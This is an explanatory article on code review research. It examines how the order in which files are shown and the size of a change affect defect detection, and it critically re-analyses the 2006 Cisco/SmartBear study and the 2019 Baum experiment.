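# File order, change size and defect detection in software code review

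## How code changes are shown to reviewers and how detection is measured

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it is merged into the main code. Companies such as Google and Microsoft rely on code review, as do most large open-source projects, partly to catch defects. Since 2006, researchers have reported that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes and give less attention to files further down the change's file list.

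Take a small online shop whose developer has just added a discount for members. The work touches five files. The developer submits the edits together (the code change) as a pull request, which is a proposal on a platform such as GitHub to merge them into the shared code. A colleague with half an hour before a meeting opens it and sees the files in this order:

1. src/billing/Discount.java
2. src/billing/Invoice.java
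3. src/members/Level.java
4. src/shipping/Quote.java
5. test/billing/DiscountTest.java

The colleague starts at the top, reads the first file carefully for twelve minutes, spends nine on the second, and has three left by the fourth. The files are listed alphabetically by path, so their order doesn't reflect what the change does. Level.java, which defines the membership levels that the whole discount depends on, comes third. The test comes last, although it would have shown what the author meant the code to do.

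The code also has a bug. Discount.java returns 10 to mean ten per cent, but Quote.java treats that number as a fraction, so the shop takes a thousand per cent off. Neither file looks wrong alone. Researchers call this a delocalised defect, a fault that a reader finds only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code.

Reviewers see each file as a diff, which shows old and new code side by side or line by line. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, describe the usual arrangement, in which added and deleted lines appear with some unchanged lines around them for context, and files appear in alphabetical order by path. The edits within a file form change parts, which are connected pieces such as all the edits to one method. The reviewer attaches comments to particular lines and then submits the review as a plain comment, an approval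 or a request for changes.

According to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, a request for changes blocks merging only if the project has set a rule to that effect, and owners and administrators can merge without an approving review. The guide recommends reviewing one file at a time and marking each as "Viewed", which collapses the file and moves a progress bar. However, a reviewer can mark a file as "Viewed" without reading it.

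Gerrit, the other review tool that researchers study most, also lists files alphabetically by default. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, point out that org/Controller.java will therefore always precede org/Model.java, and that most reviewers begin in the order the tool gives them. In July 2025, GitHub began listing folders before loose files at the same level of the file tree, though the path still determines the order (*Pull request “Files changed” public preview experience*). GitHub's redesigned page, which marks files in the tree that have comments, errors or warnings, became the default for everyone in January 2026 (*Improved pull request files changed page on by default*, 2026). Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, describe the default order as a choice of predictability and simple implementation over relevance to the change.

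### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the strict procedure IBM had been using, in which a team went through the material together instead of one reviewer setting the pace. A good team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the coder and a tester. The process consisted of an overview, individual preparation, the inspection meeting, rework and a follow-up. In the meeting, a "reader", usually the coder, talked the others through the material, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The team had to look for errors and leave the solutions for later.

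Fagan also reported that, for operating systems and similar code, people prepared at about 125 lines an hour and inspected at about 150. Sessions were to last no more than two hours, because teams' ability to detect errors tended to dwindle after that and recover once they had done something else. If the author reworked more than five per cent of the material after the inspection, the team inspected all of it again. The whole process took about 90 to 100 people-hours in systems programming.

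Many organisations could not afford that. By 2013 a lighter, informal, tool-based alternative had emerged, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025). Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, call the newer practice change-based review, because the team now decides what to read based on what has just changed. It is much cheaper, and reviewers can do it whenever they like. But a pull request has no equivalent of Fagan's reader, whose role had the side effect of giving the last page of the listing the same treatment as the first.

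### Three measures that can disagree

Fagan also defined the measure that matters most here, the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the total number in the product before the inspection. He called it "error detection efficiency", but researchers now call it "effectiveness" and use "efficiency" for the number of defects found per hour of review. A third measure, defect density, is the number of defects found per 1,000 lines reviewed.

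The three sound similar. Suppose the shop's pull request has 400 changed lines and ten defects. The first row below shows the half-hour review, and each other row changes something about it.

| Review | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Effectiveness | Efficiency (per hour) | Defect density (per 1,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 400 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 8 | 10 |
| A full hour | 400 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 | 15 |
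| Half an hour, with 400 faultless lines added | 800 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| Half an hour, with a more careless author | 400 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 12 | 15 |

Reviewing for the full hour raises effectiveness but lowers efficiency, because reviewers find the easy defects first. Adding harmless lines to the pull request halves the defect density, even though the reviewer finds the same defects. When the author is careless, efficiency and density both rise, so the reviewer appears to do better while missing fourteen defects instead of six. The second and fourth rows have the same density, but the fourth has twice the efficiency. Effectiveness is the only measure on which the full-hour review scores highest.

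Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a count of the errors the reviewer missed. The usual workaround is to count the errors found later, as Fagan did for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Testing then found another 8 per 1,000, and acceptance tests and six months of use found none, so Fagan calculated the inspections' effectiveness as 82 per cent. The total of 46 errors per 1,000 statements excludes any that nobody had found by then.

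Defect density is appealing because it can be calculated without knowing the total number of defects present. Fagan used it to rank modules by how error-prone they were, on the condition that all inspections catch about the same share of the defects present. If they catch half, a module in which ten defects were found still contains ten more. When the share varies, a low density can result from either clean code or a poor review, and density alone can't distinguish between them. This is a serious problem for comparing small and large changes, because it is uncertain whether reviewers catch the same share of defects in both.

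### Why comments are a weak stand-in

Studies of real projects mostly count review comments, because the platform stores them. Most comments concern maintainability rather than bugs in the ordinary sense. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 371 from 23 reviews by student groups. Mäntylä attended and recorded the company's meetings. About 75 per cent of the defects affected maintainability ("evolvability" in the paper) but not the software's visible behaviour. Examples include uninformative names, duplicated code and a function that belongs in another module. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77 per cent at the company and 85 per cent among the students.

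These figures depend partly on how the study was set up and what it counted as a defect. Developers had already tested the code before the review, so some functional faults were gone. Mäntylä and Lassenius also counted anything the review team agreed was a deviation from quality, while a stricter definition would include only what can make the program fail. However, they put doubtful cases in the functional group, which if anything lowers the maintainability share. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports that Beller and colleagues found a similar split in tool-based review, with 75 per cent maintainability and 25 per cent functional. The pattern seems to be specific to human reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, with 75.9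 per cent of its comments on functional matters.

A file with no comments is even harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues list several possible reasons: the file is correct, or the reviewer inspected it without commenting, overlooked it, or was tired by then. In the shop's pull request, the reviewer might read Level.java twice and find it fine, then skim Quote.java in a minute, leaving no comments on either. Pull requests without comments are common. Of the 219,476 that Fregnan and colleagues collected from popular Java projects, only 26,685 had even one review comment from a human. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that other studies put the share without comments lower, at 64.7 per cent. The share depends on the sample, but it is high in both cases.

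One comment can also cover several problems, as when a reviewer sees the same mistake in six places, comments once and asks the author to fix them all. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests by hand and found such comments in eight, too few to seriously distort a large count. A comment does show that someone looked at that line closely enough to have an opinion. Comment counts are therefore usable as a rough measure of attention, but they are a poor measure of defects caught and do not measure defects missed.

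### Planted faults and project histories

To measure how well reviewers detect defects, researchers plant known faults, called seeded defects, in the code and check each participant's remarks against them. Fregnan and colleagues, for example, counted a defect as found only if a remark was close to it and clearly described it. When participants are randomly assigned to different versions of the task, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to what the researchers varied.

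Experiments are less realistic than everyday code reviews, especially in the length of the changes. In one experiment, the code change had five files of 44 to 63 lines each, because the researchers expected more participants to give up on a longer one. The reviewers did not know the project, and the researchers used two planted faults to represent all kinds of fault. Experiments therefore provide the least evidence about very long changes, which are the ones people worry about most.

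Mining project histories has the opposite strengths because it uses records of reviews that developers have already finished, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, including long reviews, with real code and real consequences. Nobody knows how many defects were in that code, so researchers rely on traces such as comments or later bug fixes. A file that soon needs a fix may have contained a defect that the reviewer missed, but the defect may also have been introduced after the review, or the file may simply change often.

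Mined data also makes it hard to separate causes. Test files tend to come last alphabetically and to attract few comments wherever they appear, so a naive count would attribute their low number of comments entirely to position. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but only those they have thought of and measured. Data on change size has a similar problem. Rigby and colleagues found in open-source data that reviewers of larger changes report more defects. Baum and colleagues suspect that this result combines two opposing effects, with larger changes containing more defects but reviewers catching a smaller share of them. Researchers cannot separate these effects using the project records.

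### Reading an odds ratio

Both kinds of study often report results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, or p/(1−p). Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers find a seeded defect with a checklist, and 40 of 100 others find it without one. The odds of finding the defect are 60/40 = 1.5 with the checklist and 40/60 ≈ 0.67 without it, so the odds ratio is (60/40)/(40/60) = 2.25.

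The checklist raised the probability of detection from 40 to 60 per cent, which made detection 1.5 times as likely, although the odds ratio is 2.25. Similarly, the odds of detection are 56 per cent lower without the checklist (1/2.25 ≈ 0.44), but the probability is only a third lower. The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities differ widely when the event is common but are nearly equal when it is rare. If 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other find the defect, the odds ratio is 2.02, so "twice as likely" is a close approximation.

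In regression models, an odds ratio often applies to each additional unit of a variable, so it compounds. If each extra file multiplies the odds that a given file gets a comment by 0.9, ten extra files multiply them by 0.9 ten times, or by about 0.35. A file with a 20 per cent chance of a comment (odds of 0.25) would then have about an 8 per cent chance.

### Two proposed explanations

Researchers usually offer two explanations from psychology for why the size of a change or the position of a file might matter even to a competent reviewer. One is working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person is using it, for instance to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. It has room for only a few separate items, though a practised reader can group several items into one. Psychologists measure its capacity by having people remember a series of items while doing another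 task in between. The shop's reviewer needs working memory to remember, on reaching Quote.java, that Discount.java returned a 10.

The other is attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence and so remember them less well. Fregnan and colleagues give the example of a student who has more trouble learning the terms at the end of a list. Fagan's two-hour limit rested on a similar observation about teams, although it concerned time spent working rather than position in a list.

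If working memory is the bottleneck, detection should drop most for delocalised defects, and reviewers with a larger capacity should find more of them. If attention simply fades, any defect in a late file should be harder to catch, even one that a reader could spot from a single line. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a reviewer may also use up working memory on the early files and have less of it for the late ones. The colleague with half an hour before a meeting might also miss the bug in Quote.java simply because time ran out.

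## The 2006 Cisco study: review size and defects found per line

The best-known advice about change size is to review at most 200 to 400 lines at a time. It comes from a study of the Cisco team that developed MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every code change before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

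Cisco ran the study with SmartBear, which made and sold Code Collaborator, the review tool the team used. SmartBear published the results in its own book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. In a footnote to another chapter, *Five Types of Review*, the author acknowledges working for the company that sells the tool. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check the conclusions, most of which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

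SmartBear described the procedure in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side in a browser, clicked on a line to comment, and could log a remark as a defect. The code's author then fixed it and uploaded it again until every reviewer was satisfied. The tool automatically recorded the lines, hours and defects. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that line counts for code review should include blank lines and comments, because reviewers often find problems in the comments. A 200-line limit counted that way covers rather fewer than 200 lines of working code.

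The defect log turned out to be unreliable, so SmartBear picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and read the discussions, according to Mike Conley's blog post on the study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. SmartBear defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. This broad definition counts improving a variable name the same as fixing a crash. In 61 per cent of the sampled reviews, nobody found any defects. The others ranged evenly from 10 to 130 defects per 1,000 lines, and the average for the whole sample was 32.

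Conley had expected far fewer reviews without defects and wondered whether those reviews were mostly very long or only a line or two, but SmartBear didn't check whether this was so.

### The limits on size, speed and time

SmartBear found that defect density dropped sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Below that, it was often several times the average. SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, and said the exact boundary could be read from the data. The Cisco team's own reviews averaged 1,280 lines (3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews), although a few enormous reviews could account for much of that.

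SmartBear recommended reading code at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, a limit two to three times the pace Fagan had reported for inspections. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, the number of defects found per line was below average in 87 per cent of cases. SmartBear concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

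The time limit was 60 minutes, or 90 at most. In AgileConnection, SmartBear derived the 60-minute limit from the other two limits, which were that nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour. This doesn't follow, because a maximum speed sets the minimum time that a given amount of code should take. Someone who reads 400 lines carefully, at 200 lines an hour, obeys both limits and needs two hours.

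SmartBear pointed out that the one-hour limit agrees with common knowledge about concentration, and counted this in favour of the whole study. The derivation adds no evidence for the limit, though the advice may still be sensible. Fagan also set a time limit, of two hours, and Conley reports that the book chapter describes a sharp drop in detection after about an hour.

### What a fixed hour does to the curve

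SmartBear also reported that reviewers found roughly the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the review. It told readers to expect about 15 an hour, and more only for very small reviews. This finding gets much less attention than the 200-line limit, but it affects how that limit should be interpreted.

A fixed time budget alone can produce a falling curve like SmartBear's. If a reviewer finds 15 defects in one hour and then stops, the defect density is 75 per 1,000 lines for a 200-line change and 15 per 1,000 lines for a 1,000-line change, even though the reviewer is equally skilled and alert both times.

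The study could not measure how many defects each change contained, so the table uses assumed counts. In one column, every change has 20 defects, which might happen if the extra lines in the long changes are mostly code that the author moved without altering. In the last column, defects increase in proportion to lines, at 20 for every 200 lines.

| Lines in the change | Defects found in one hour | Defect density (per 1,000 lines) | Effectiveness with 20 defects in every change | Effectiveness with 20 defects per 200 lines |
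|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| 400 | 15 | 37.5 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 75% | 15% |

The density is the same under both assumptions, but under one the reviewer does equally well on every change, and under the other the reviewer misses 85 per cent of the defects in the longest change. SmartBear called density a measure of "review effectiveness", reasoning that if two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects is the more effective reviewer. This reasoning does not apply to reviews of different code.

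The last column is probably closer to ordinary work, since more new code usually means more mistakes. If so, reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects in large changes, as the 200-line rule implies. But the cause is a shortage of time, so splitting the change helps here only if it leads reviewers to spend more time. If a team divides the 1,000 lines into five changes of 200 and the reviewer still has one hour for all of them, each gets twelve minutes. At 15 defects an hour, the reviewer finds three in each, or 15 in total, the same as before.

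SmartBear's original explanation was also about time. In 2006 it wrote that a reviewer doesn't want to spend weeks on a review and so inevitably does a worse job on each file. Its current web page, *Best Practices for Code Review*, instead attributes the limit to how much information the brain can process at a time. That may also be true, but the Cisco data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

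The speed limit has the same weakness. Defect density is defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, so if reviewers find defects at a constant hourly rate, density must fall as they read faster. At 15 defects an hour, density falls to the study's average of 32 per 1,000 lines at a reading speed of about 470 lines an hour. SmartBear saw most reviews drop below average at 450 lines an hour. The speed limit is therefore close to what a constant rate predicts, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a separate finding.

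However, "constant" overstates how steady that rate was. SmartBear based the claim on reviewers finding fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94 per cent of reviews, regardless of size. If this refers to the same sample, 61 per cent of the reviews were under 20 automatically because reviewers found no defects, and about 15 per cent of the rest were at 20 or more. Conley was also bothered that the rate apparently didn't depend on the quality of the code or the experience of the reviewer.

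The fixed-time explanation has a more serious problem. If every reviewer spent the same hour, reading speed would rise in proportion to the size of the change, but SmartBear found no clear correlation between the two, except among a few novices. SmartBear's findings also can't all be exactly right. If neither reading speed nor defects found per hour depends on size, defects per line can't depend on it either, yet defects per line fell as changes grew. At least one of these results must be a loose approximation. The fixed-time argument therefore shows that the curve could arise without any loss of attention, but not that it did at Cisco.

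Very small changes also make the curve look steeper. One defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 defects per 1,000 lines, while one defect in a 500-line change gives 2. A 20-line change can't have a density between 0 and 50. This doesn't alter the average for small changes, but it spreads their densities widely, and on a chart with one point per review, the high points on the left stand out most.

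### The yield of 70 to 90 per cent

The 200-line rule is often accompanied by a more specific claim. According to SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a team that reviews 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should get a yield of 70 to 90 per cent, meaning that it would find seven to nine of every ten defects. The current page repeats these figures.

This is a claim about effectiveness, but SmartBear counted only the defects reviewers found in 300 reviews. It planted no faults and, unlike Fagan, reported no follow-up to see what reviewers had missed. Its white paper defines density as the number of defects found, "not how many there are", a few lines from the chart meant to support the yield. The yield figure did not come from the density measurements at Cisco, but it may come from older inspection research or from experience with customers.

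Other companies have repeated the rule in modified form. Atlassian's *code review best practices*, from the company behind the code-hosting service Bitbucket, credits Cisco with the limit and adds that reviewers find most bugs in the first 200 lines. SmartBear compared short reviews with long ones, which doesn't show where in a 1,000-line change the reviewers found defects.

SmartBear's claim that light reviews find as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time also lacks a direct test. The Cisco team held no formal inspections of the same code. SmartBear instead compared its results with those of earlier studies elsewhere. As Conley notes, it acknowledged the lack of a control group and suggested that a future study use both methods on the same code.

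### When authors annotate their own changes

In about 15 per cent of the reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewers before the review began. These notes, which were separate from the comments in the code, explained the reasons for each edit and suggested which files to look at first. Some reviewers therefore had the author's suggested order as well as the tool's.

Reviewers logged far fewer defects in annotated changes. Defect density never exceeded 30 per 1,000 lines and was most often zero. The zeros alone are weak evidence, since most reviews in the sample had no defects, but chance is unlikely to explain the absence of densities above 30. If annotated reviews made up 15 per cent of the 300 that SmartBear read, there were about 45, and about 18 of those would be expected to have defects. Given how evenly the densities were spread, about 15 of the 18 should have been above 30.

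SmartBear considered two other explanations for the low defect density in annotated reviews. Authors who have to explain their code may notice and fix their own mistakes first, leaving fewer for the reviewer. Or the notes may make the reviewer complacent. If the author writes that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer may check that it does without asking whether it should. The low density fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether annotating is an excellent habit or a harmful one.

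To decide whether authors had been careful or reviewers had stopped thinking, SmartBear read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews, which would be most of the 375 or so in the study. It firmly favored the first explanation. Reviewers often argued with the notes, asked questions or started discussions about other lines, so they were evidently still thinking.

Conley was not convinced, and from experience found it more plausible that the reviewers had become complacent. A reviewer whom the author guides through the code is "in the passenger seat" and less inclined to object when the explanation sounds solid. Conley wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which SmartBear did not report. This seems the right figure to ask for, because reviewers could have a lively discussion of other lines and still trust the annotated ones too much. Even a low count, though,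 would leave open whether the author had already removed the defects.

Another possibility is that annotation changed nothing. Authors chose for themselves whether to write notes, and those who did may be the ones who write careful code anyway. SmartBear's remark that the annotating authors were conscientious is equally consistent with this explanation. In the white paper, the company describes annotation as an idea it tested at Cisco, but in AgileConnection it calls annotation a behaviour it noticed during the study, with completely unexpected results. Jack Ganssle, an embedded systems consultant who reviewed the book, also found it unclear what "annotates" meant and how it differed from decent commenting.

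To test this, researchers would need to plant defects in code and randomly assign reviewers to see it with or without misleading notes. The result matters more now that some authors have an AI write their notes.

### Other field data on size

In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent centre for optical networking in Nuremberg. They modelled the number of defects found rather than defect density, with size and preparation effort as separate influences. They warned about an earlier study that had related defect density to size, because size then appears on both sides of the equation, a problem SmartBear's chart shares.

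Their model allowed for diminishing returns, using curves of the form A = αB^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β were 0.5, for example, doubling B would multiply A by only about 1.4. They found that the number of defects detected depended mainly on reviewers' preparation effort, and less on document size. Size also had only a limited influence on effort, so reviewers did not give longer documents proportionally more time, which the fixed-time argument requires.

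This supports that argument better than anything from Cisco, although only 101 of the 340 reviews were of code and the rest were of specifications and designs. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because reviewers may spend longer on a document when they keep finding defects in it. And since the measure of effort summed all the reviewers' time, part of its influence may come from having more reviewers.

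In open-source projects, larger changes produce more remarks in total. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied email reviews in six projects, including Linux and Apache. The projects kept no list of defects, so the researchers counted each place where a reviewer had inserted a remark in the quoted code, including questions and misunderstandings. With other factors equal, doubling a change from 17 to 34 lines raised the number of remarks by 12 per cent. Doubling the number of reviewers raised it by 46 per cent.

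Twelve per cent more issues in twice as many lines means about 44 per cent fewer issues per line, so the same data could be used to claim that large changes get more scrutiny or that they get less. Issues per line were already falling steeply around the median change size, which was between 11 and 32 lines in these projects, far below SmartBear's limit. Rigby and colleagues' curve has no bend at 200 lines or anywhere else, which makes it doubtful that 200 is a natural boundary. Part of the steepness is an artefact, however, because they left out changes that received no reply, so even a three-line change in their data had at least one issue.

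Dos Santos and Nunes (2018), in *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, examined 8,329 reviews from a company that develops an operating system for routers and switches. Comments per 100 lines fell as changes grew to about 600 lines, then levelled off. Larger changes also took longer to review, measured in calendar days rather than hours of reading, but not in proportion to their size. Changes of 601 to 800 lines took only about twice as long as changes a tenth of the size.

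The comment figures need the same caution as SmartBear's densities, and perhaps more, because dos Santos and Nunes counted votes as comments. A single approval therefore counts as ten comments per 100 lines on a ten-line change but only 0.1 on a 1,000-line change, even if both reviewers read every word of the larger change.

They also found that the larger the change, the smaller the share of invited reviewers who commented or voted at all, a result that does not involve dividing by lines. This suggests that, besides getting tired or running out of time, some reviewers may be put off by the length of a large change and never start. But the company's review tool automatically invited whoever had last edited the affected files. A large change probably brought in more such people, including some who no longer had anything to do with the code, and that would lower the share even if nobody was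 put off.

Dos Santos and Nunes also summarise a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues at Microsoft, who measured change size in files and used a model to classify review comments as useful or not from their text. In some projects, the proportion of useful comments was 10 per cent lower for changes to 40 files than for changes to a single file, a modest decline for such a large difference in size. A reviewer can write useful comments and still miss many defects, so this proportion does not measure defect detection.

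Of the field studies, the one by Raz and Yaung in 1997 comes closest to showing what share of the defects reviewers catch. They studied design inspections in industry and, as Baum and colleagues report, found that detection was more effective when the inspectors had less material. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, they also found that reviews without enough preparation were not fully effective, so time mattered here too. But these were formal inspections of designs. Baum and colleagues knew of no detailed data from a controlled setting on reviews of code changes, and they ran an experiment with seeded defects to provide some.

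## The 2019 Baum experiment: small and large changes, good and bad orders

The experiment also tested a theory about reading order. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (2017), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked how a review tool should arrange the pieces of a change. They first checked how closely reviewers follow the arrangement they get.

The researchers added logging to the review tool of a company with about 20 developers and recorded 292 reviews in autumn 2016. In 156 of the reviews (53 per cent), the reviewer began with the file the tool showed first. The median change had 11.5 files, so reviewers choosing at random would have started with that file far less often. Reviewers then went to the next file in the tool's order in 3,071 of 8,254 moves between files (37 per cent). The default order strongly influenced where reviewers began and had a weaker influence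 on where they went next.

In the talk slides *Code review effectiveness*, Bacchelli gives the figures as "more than 50%" and "almost 40%" without mentioning that they come from a single company. The figures may be too low for a site like GitHub, because the company's reviewers worked inside a development environment (the program in which developers write code), where they could follow links between pieces of code. In 55 per cent of the reviews they also opened files outside the change. When Baum and colleagues surveyed reviewers elsewhere, 23 of 106 users of web-based tools said they always continued with whatever the tool showed next, compared with 1 of 24 users of tools built into a development environment.

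Habits may also depend on the size of the change, although the 2016 logs showed no significant link. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers do 25 reviews from their own queues. The reviewers mostly read straight through changes of up to 176 lines and six files. On larger ones, they tended to review the easy parts first, start from the core of the change, or divide it into chunks. If other experts do the same, the tool's order matters less to them on large changes, where one would expect a bad order to do the most harm. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet*, and 42.4 per cent said they follow the default order.

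### Six principles for ordering a change

To find out what reviewers would prefer, Baum and colleagues printed the parts of real changes on separate sheets of paper, shuffled them, and asked 12 developers to sort them into the best order for review and explain their choices. They developed the resulting ideas further in a survey of 201 reviewers, using abstract cases in which methods had names such as "blue" and "green". They arrived at six principles, which Baum, in *BBS Ordering Principles*, suggests would probably apply to many kinds of reading besides code review:

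1. Put related change parts as close together as possible.
2. Give the reader information before it is necessary for understanding something else.
3. If closeness and the right sequence conflict, choose closeness.
4. Treat a tight group of parts as one part when arranging the rest.
5. Parts are closest when the reader can see them on the screen at the same time.
6. Use rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible.

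In the shop's pull request, alphabetical order puts Invoice.java and Level.java between Discount.java, which returns the 10, and Quote.java, which misinterprets it. Following the principles would put Discount.java and Quote.java next to each other, with Level.java before both because the discount depends on it.

Support for the principles varied. Of 123 survey respondents, 102 preferred to have related parts together, and 14 did not. When closeness conflicted with the right sequence, 82 chose closeness and 26 chose the sequence. Of 130 respondents, 112 rated an order with no recognisable rule among the worst. The second principle has weaker support, because people disagreed about what counts as the necessary information. In the survey, 111 of 130 rated seeing a method before the methods that call it among the best options, but many interviewees wanted to see the callers first.

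All of this is opinion about which order would help. Participants in the 2017 study did not have to find any defects, and reviewers can easily be wrong about what makes defects easier to find.

### When one order is "better than" another

Baum and colleagues then turned the principles into a mathematical relation between orders, written ≥T and read as "is better than". Suppose a change has three parts, a, b and c, and that a and b are related because they contain similar code. There are six possible orders:

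- a and b are neighbours in (a, b, c), (b, a, c), (c, a, b) and (c, b, a).
- c separates them in (a, c, b) and (b, c, a).

Each order in the top row is better than each order in the bottom row. The theory gives no reason to prefer (a, b, c) to (c, a, b), since both keep the related parts together.

For larger changes, the definition compares orders by M(t), the set of related groups that an order t keeps together. An order t₁ is better than t₂ if M(t₁) contains everything in M(t₂) and at least one more group. If the two sets are equal, t₁ is better as long as none of its groups has a worse internal sequence than in t₂, judged by preferences such as "declaration before use". "Better" therefore includes "equally good".

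Suppose a fourth part, d, is related only to b. Under the fourth principle, the order (b, a, d, c) counts as keeping related parts together, even though a stands between b and d. This is because b and a are neighbours and form a group, which the definition treats as a single part that inherits b's connection to d, and this group is next to d.

Two orders often cannot be compared using this relation. If one order keeps a and b together but separates another related pair, and a second order does the reverse, neither set contains the other. Baum and colleagues left such cases open because they had too little data. The relation also does not account for how important each part is. The researchers proposed leaving clearly unimportant parts out of the review and arranging the rest to be easy to understand, instead of ranking parts by importance.

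They predicted that, other things being equal, a better order should never lower efficiency or effectiveness and should sometimes raise efficiency. They did not predict that reviewers would find a larger share of the defects. They also cited reading research showing that knowledgeable readers can learn more from a less coherent text, presumably because they have to think harder. A tool that arranges everything well might likewise make reviewers passive.

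### Three changes to a text editor

For the 2019 experiment, Baum and colleagues took three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor for programmers, and planted additional defects in them. They removed the editor's name so that participants would not look it up. The line counts cover the new version of the code as it first appeared on screen, including some unchanged lines for context.

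| Change | Files | Change parts | Lines | Defects | Of these, delocalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 3 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Large, mostly restructuring | 7 | 15 | 490 | 9 | 2 |
| Large, new search feature | 7 | 21 | 233 | 10 | 3 |

The small change let users rearrange the columns in the editor's file browser. It added a method that took a column's old position followed by its new one, but another part of the change called the method with the new position first. This swapped-arguments defect is delocalised because a reviewer has to compare the call with the definition to notice it. The small change also had two faulty boundary checks, which a reviewer could spot by reading one method.

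Fifty people completed all three reviews, 46 of them professional developers. Fifteen worked one at a time in a quiet room at a software company, and the others took part online. None had contributed to jEdit. Everyone reviewed the small change first and then the two large ones in random order, working in a browser with old and new code side by side. They had to look only for correctness defects and had no time limit. The median participant spent 84 minutes in total. Afterwards, 45 participants took a working-memory test.

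### Reviewers missed more in the large changes

On average, reviewers found 59 per cent of the defects in the small change and 35 per cent in the large ones. The Cisco data could not provide this measure of effectiveness. Reviewers also found defects faster in the small change, at 15.7 an hour compared with 9.5.

These averages depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted, and the 59 per cent comes from only three of them. For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues looked only at swapped arguments. The small change had one such defect, which 38 of the 50 reviewers found (76 per cent). The 490-line change had two, and of the 25 people who received it as their first large review, 9 found one (36 per cent) and 8 found the other.

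The same people reviewed both changes, so the comparison does not depend on one group being more skilled. For the swap that 9 of the 25 found, the results were:

- 9 people found swapped arguments in both changes.
- 6 found them in neither.
- 10 found them only in the small change.
- Nobody found them only in the large change.

Only the ten people whose results differed between the changes provide evidence about the effect of size. If size made no difference, each of them would have been as likely to succeed only on the large change as only on the small one. The chance of all ten succeeding only on the small change would then be 1 in 1,024. The other three comparisons, which covered the second swap and the people who saw the 490-line change last, gave similar results.

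Besides size, the two tasks differed in how far apart the two halves of a defect could be. In the small change, the method's definition and the faulty call were in neighbouring change parts. The 490-line change had 15 parts, and the distance between the two halves depended on the order the participant received. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore be an effect of distance. The two usually go together in everyday reviews, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to fix the problem by rearranging the files, since that can reduce distance but not size.

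The experiment also compared different changes, rather than the same change reviewed whole and in pieces, so it doesn't show that a team would find more defects by splitting a 490-line change into small ones.

### Lines were a poor guide to the workload

Dividing the number of lines by the average review time gives a rough reading speed for each change.

| Change | Average time | Lines per hour | Defects found | Effectiveness | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
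|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 lines | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 1.76 of 3 | 59% | 57 |
| 233 lines | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 3.50 of 10 | 35% | 15 |
| 490 lines | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 3.16 of 9 | 35% | 6 |

Reviewers read the 490-line change at well over 1,000 lines an hour, the speed at which SmartBear concluded that a reviewer probably isn't looking at the code. Yet they found the same share of the defects as in the 233-line change, which they read at less than half the speed. The longer change contained a lot of code that the author had only moved, which a reviewer can skim without missing much, while the shorter one had more complicated logic.

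Defect density would have been misleading here, because it was less than half as high in the 490-line change as in the 233-line change, even though reviewers did equally well on both.

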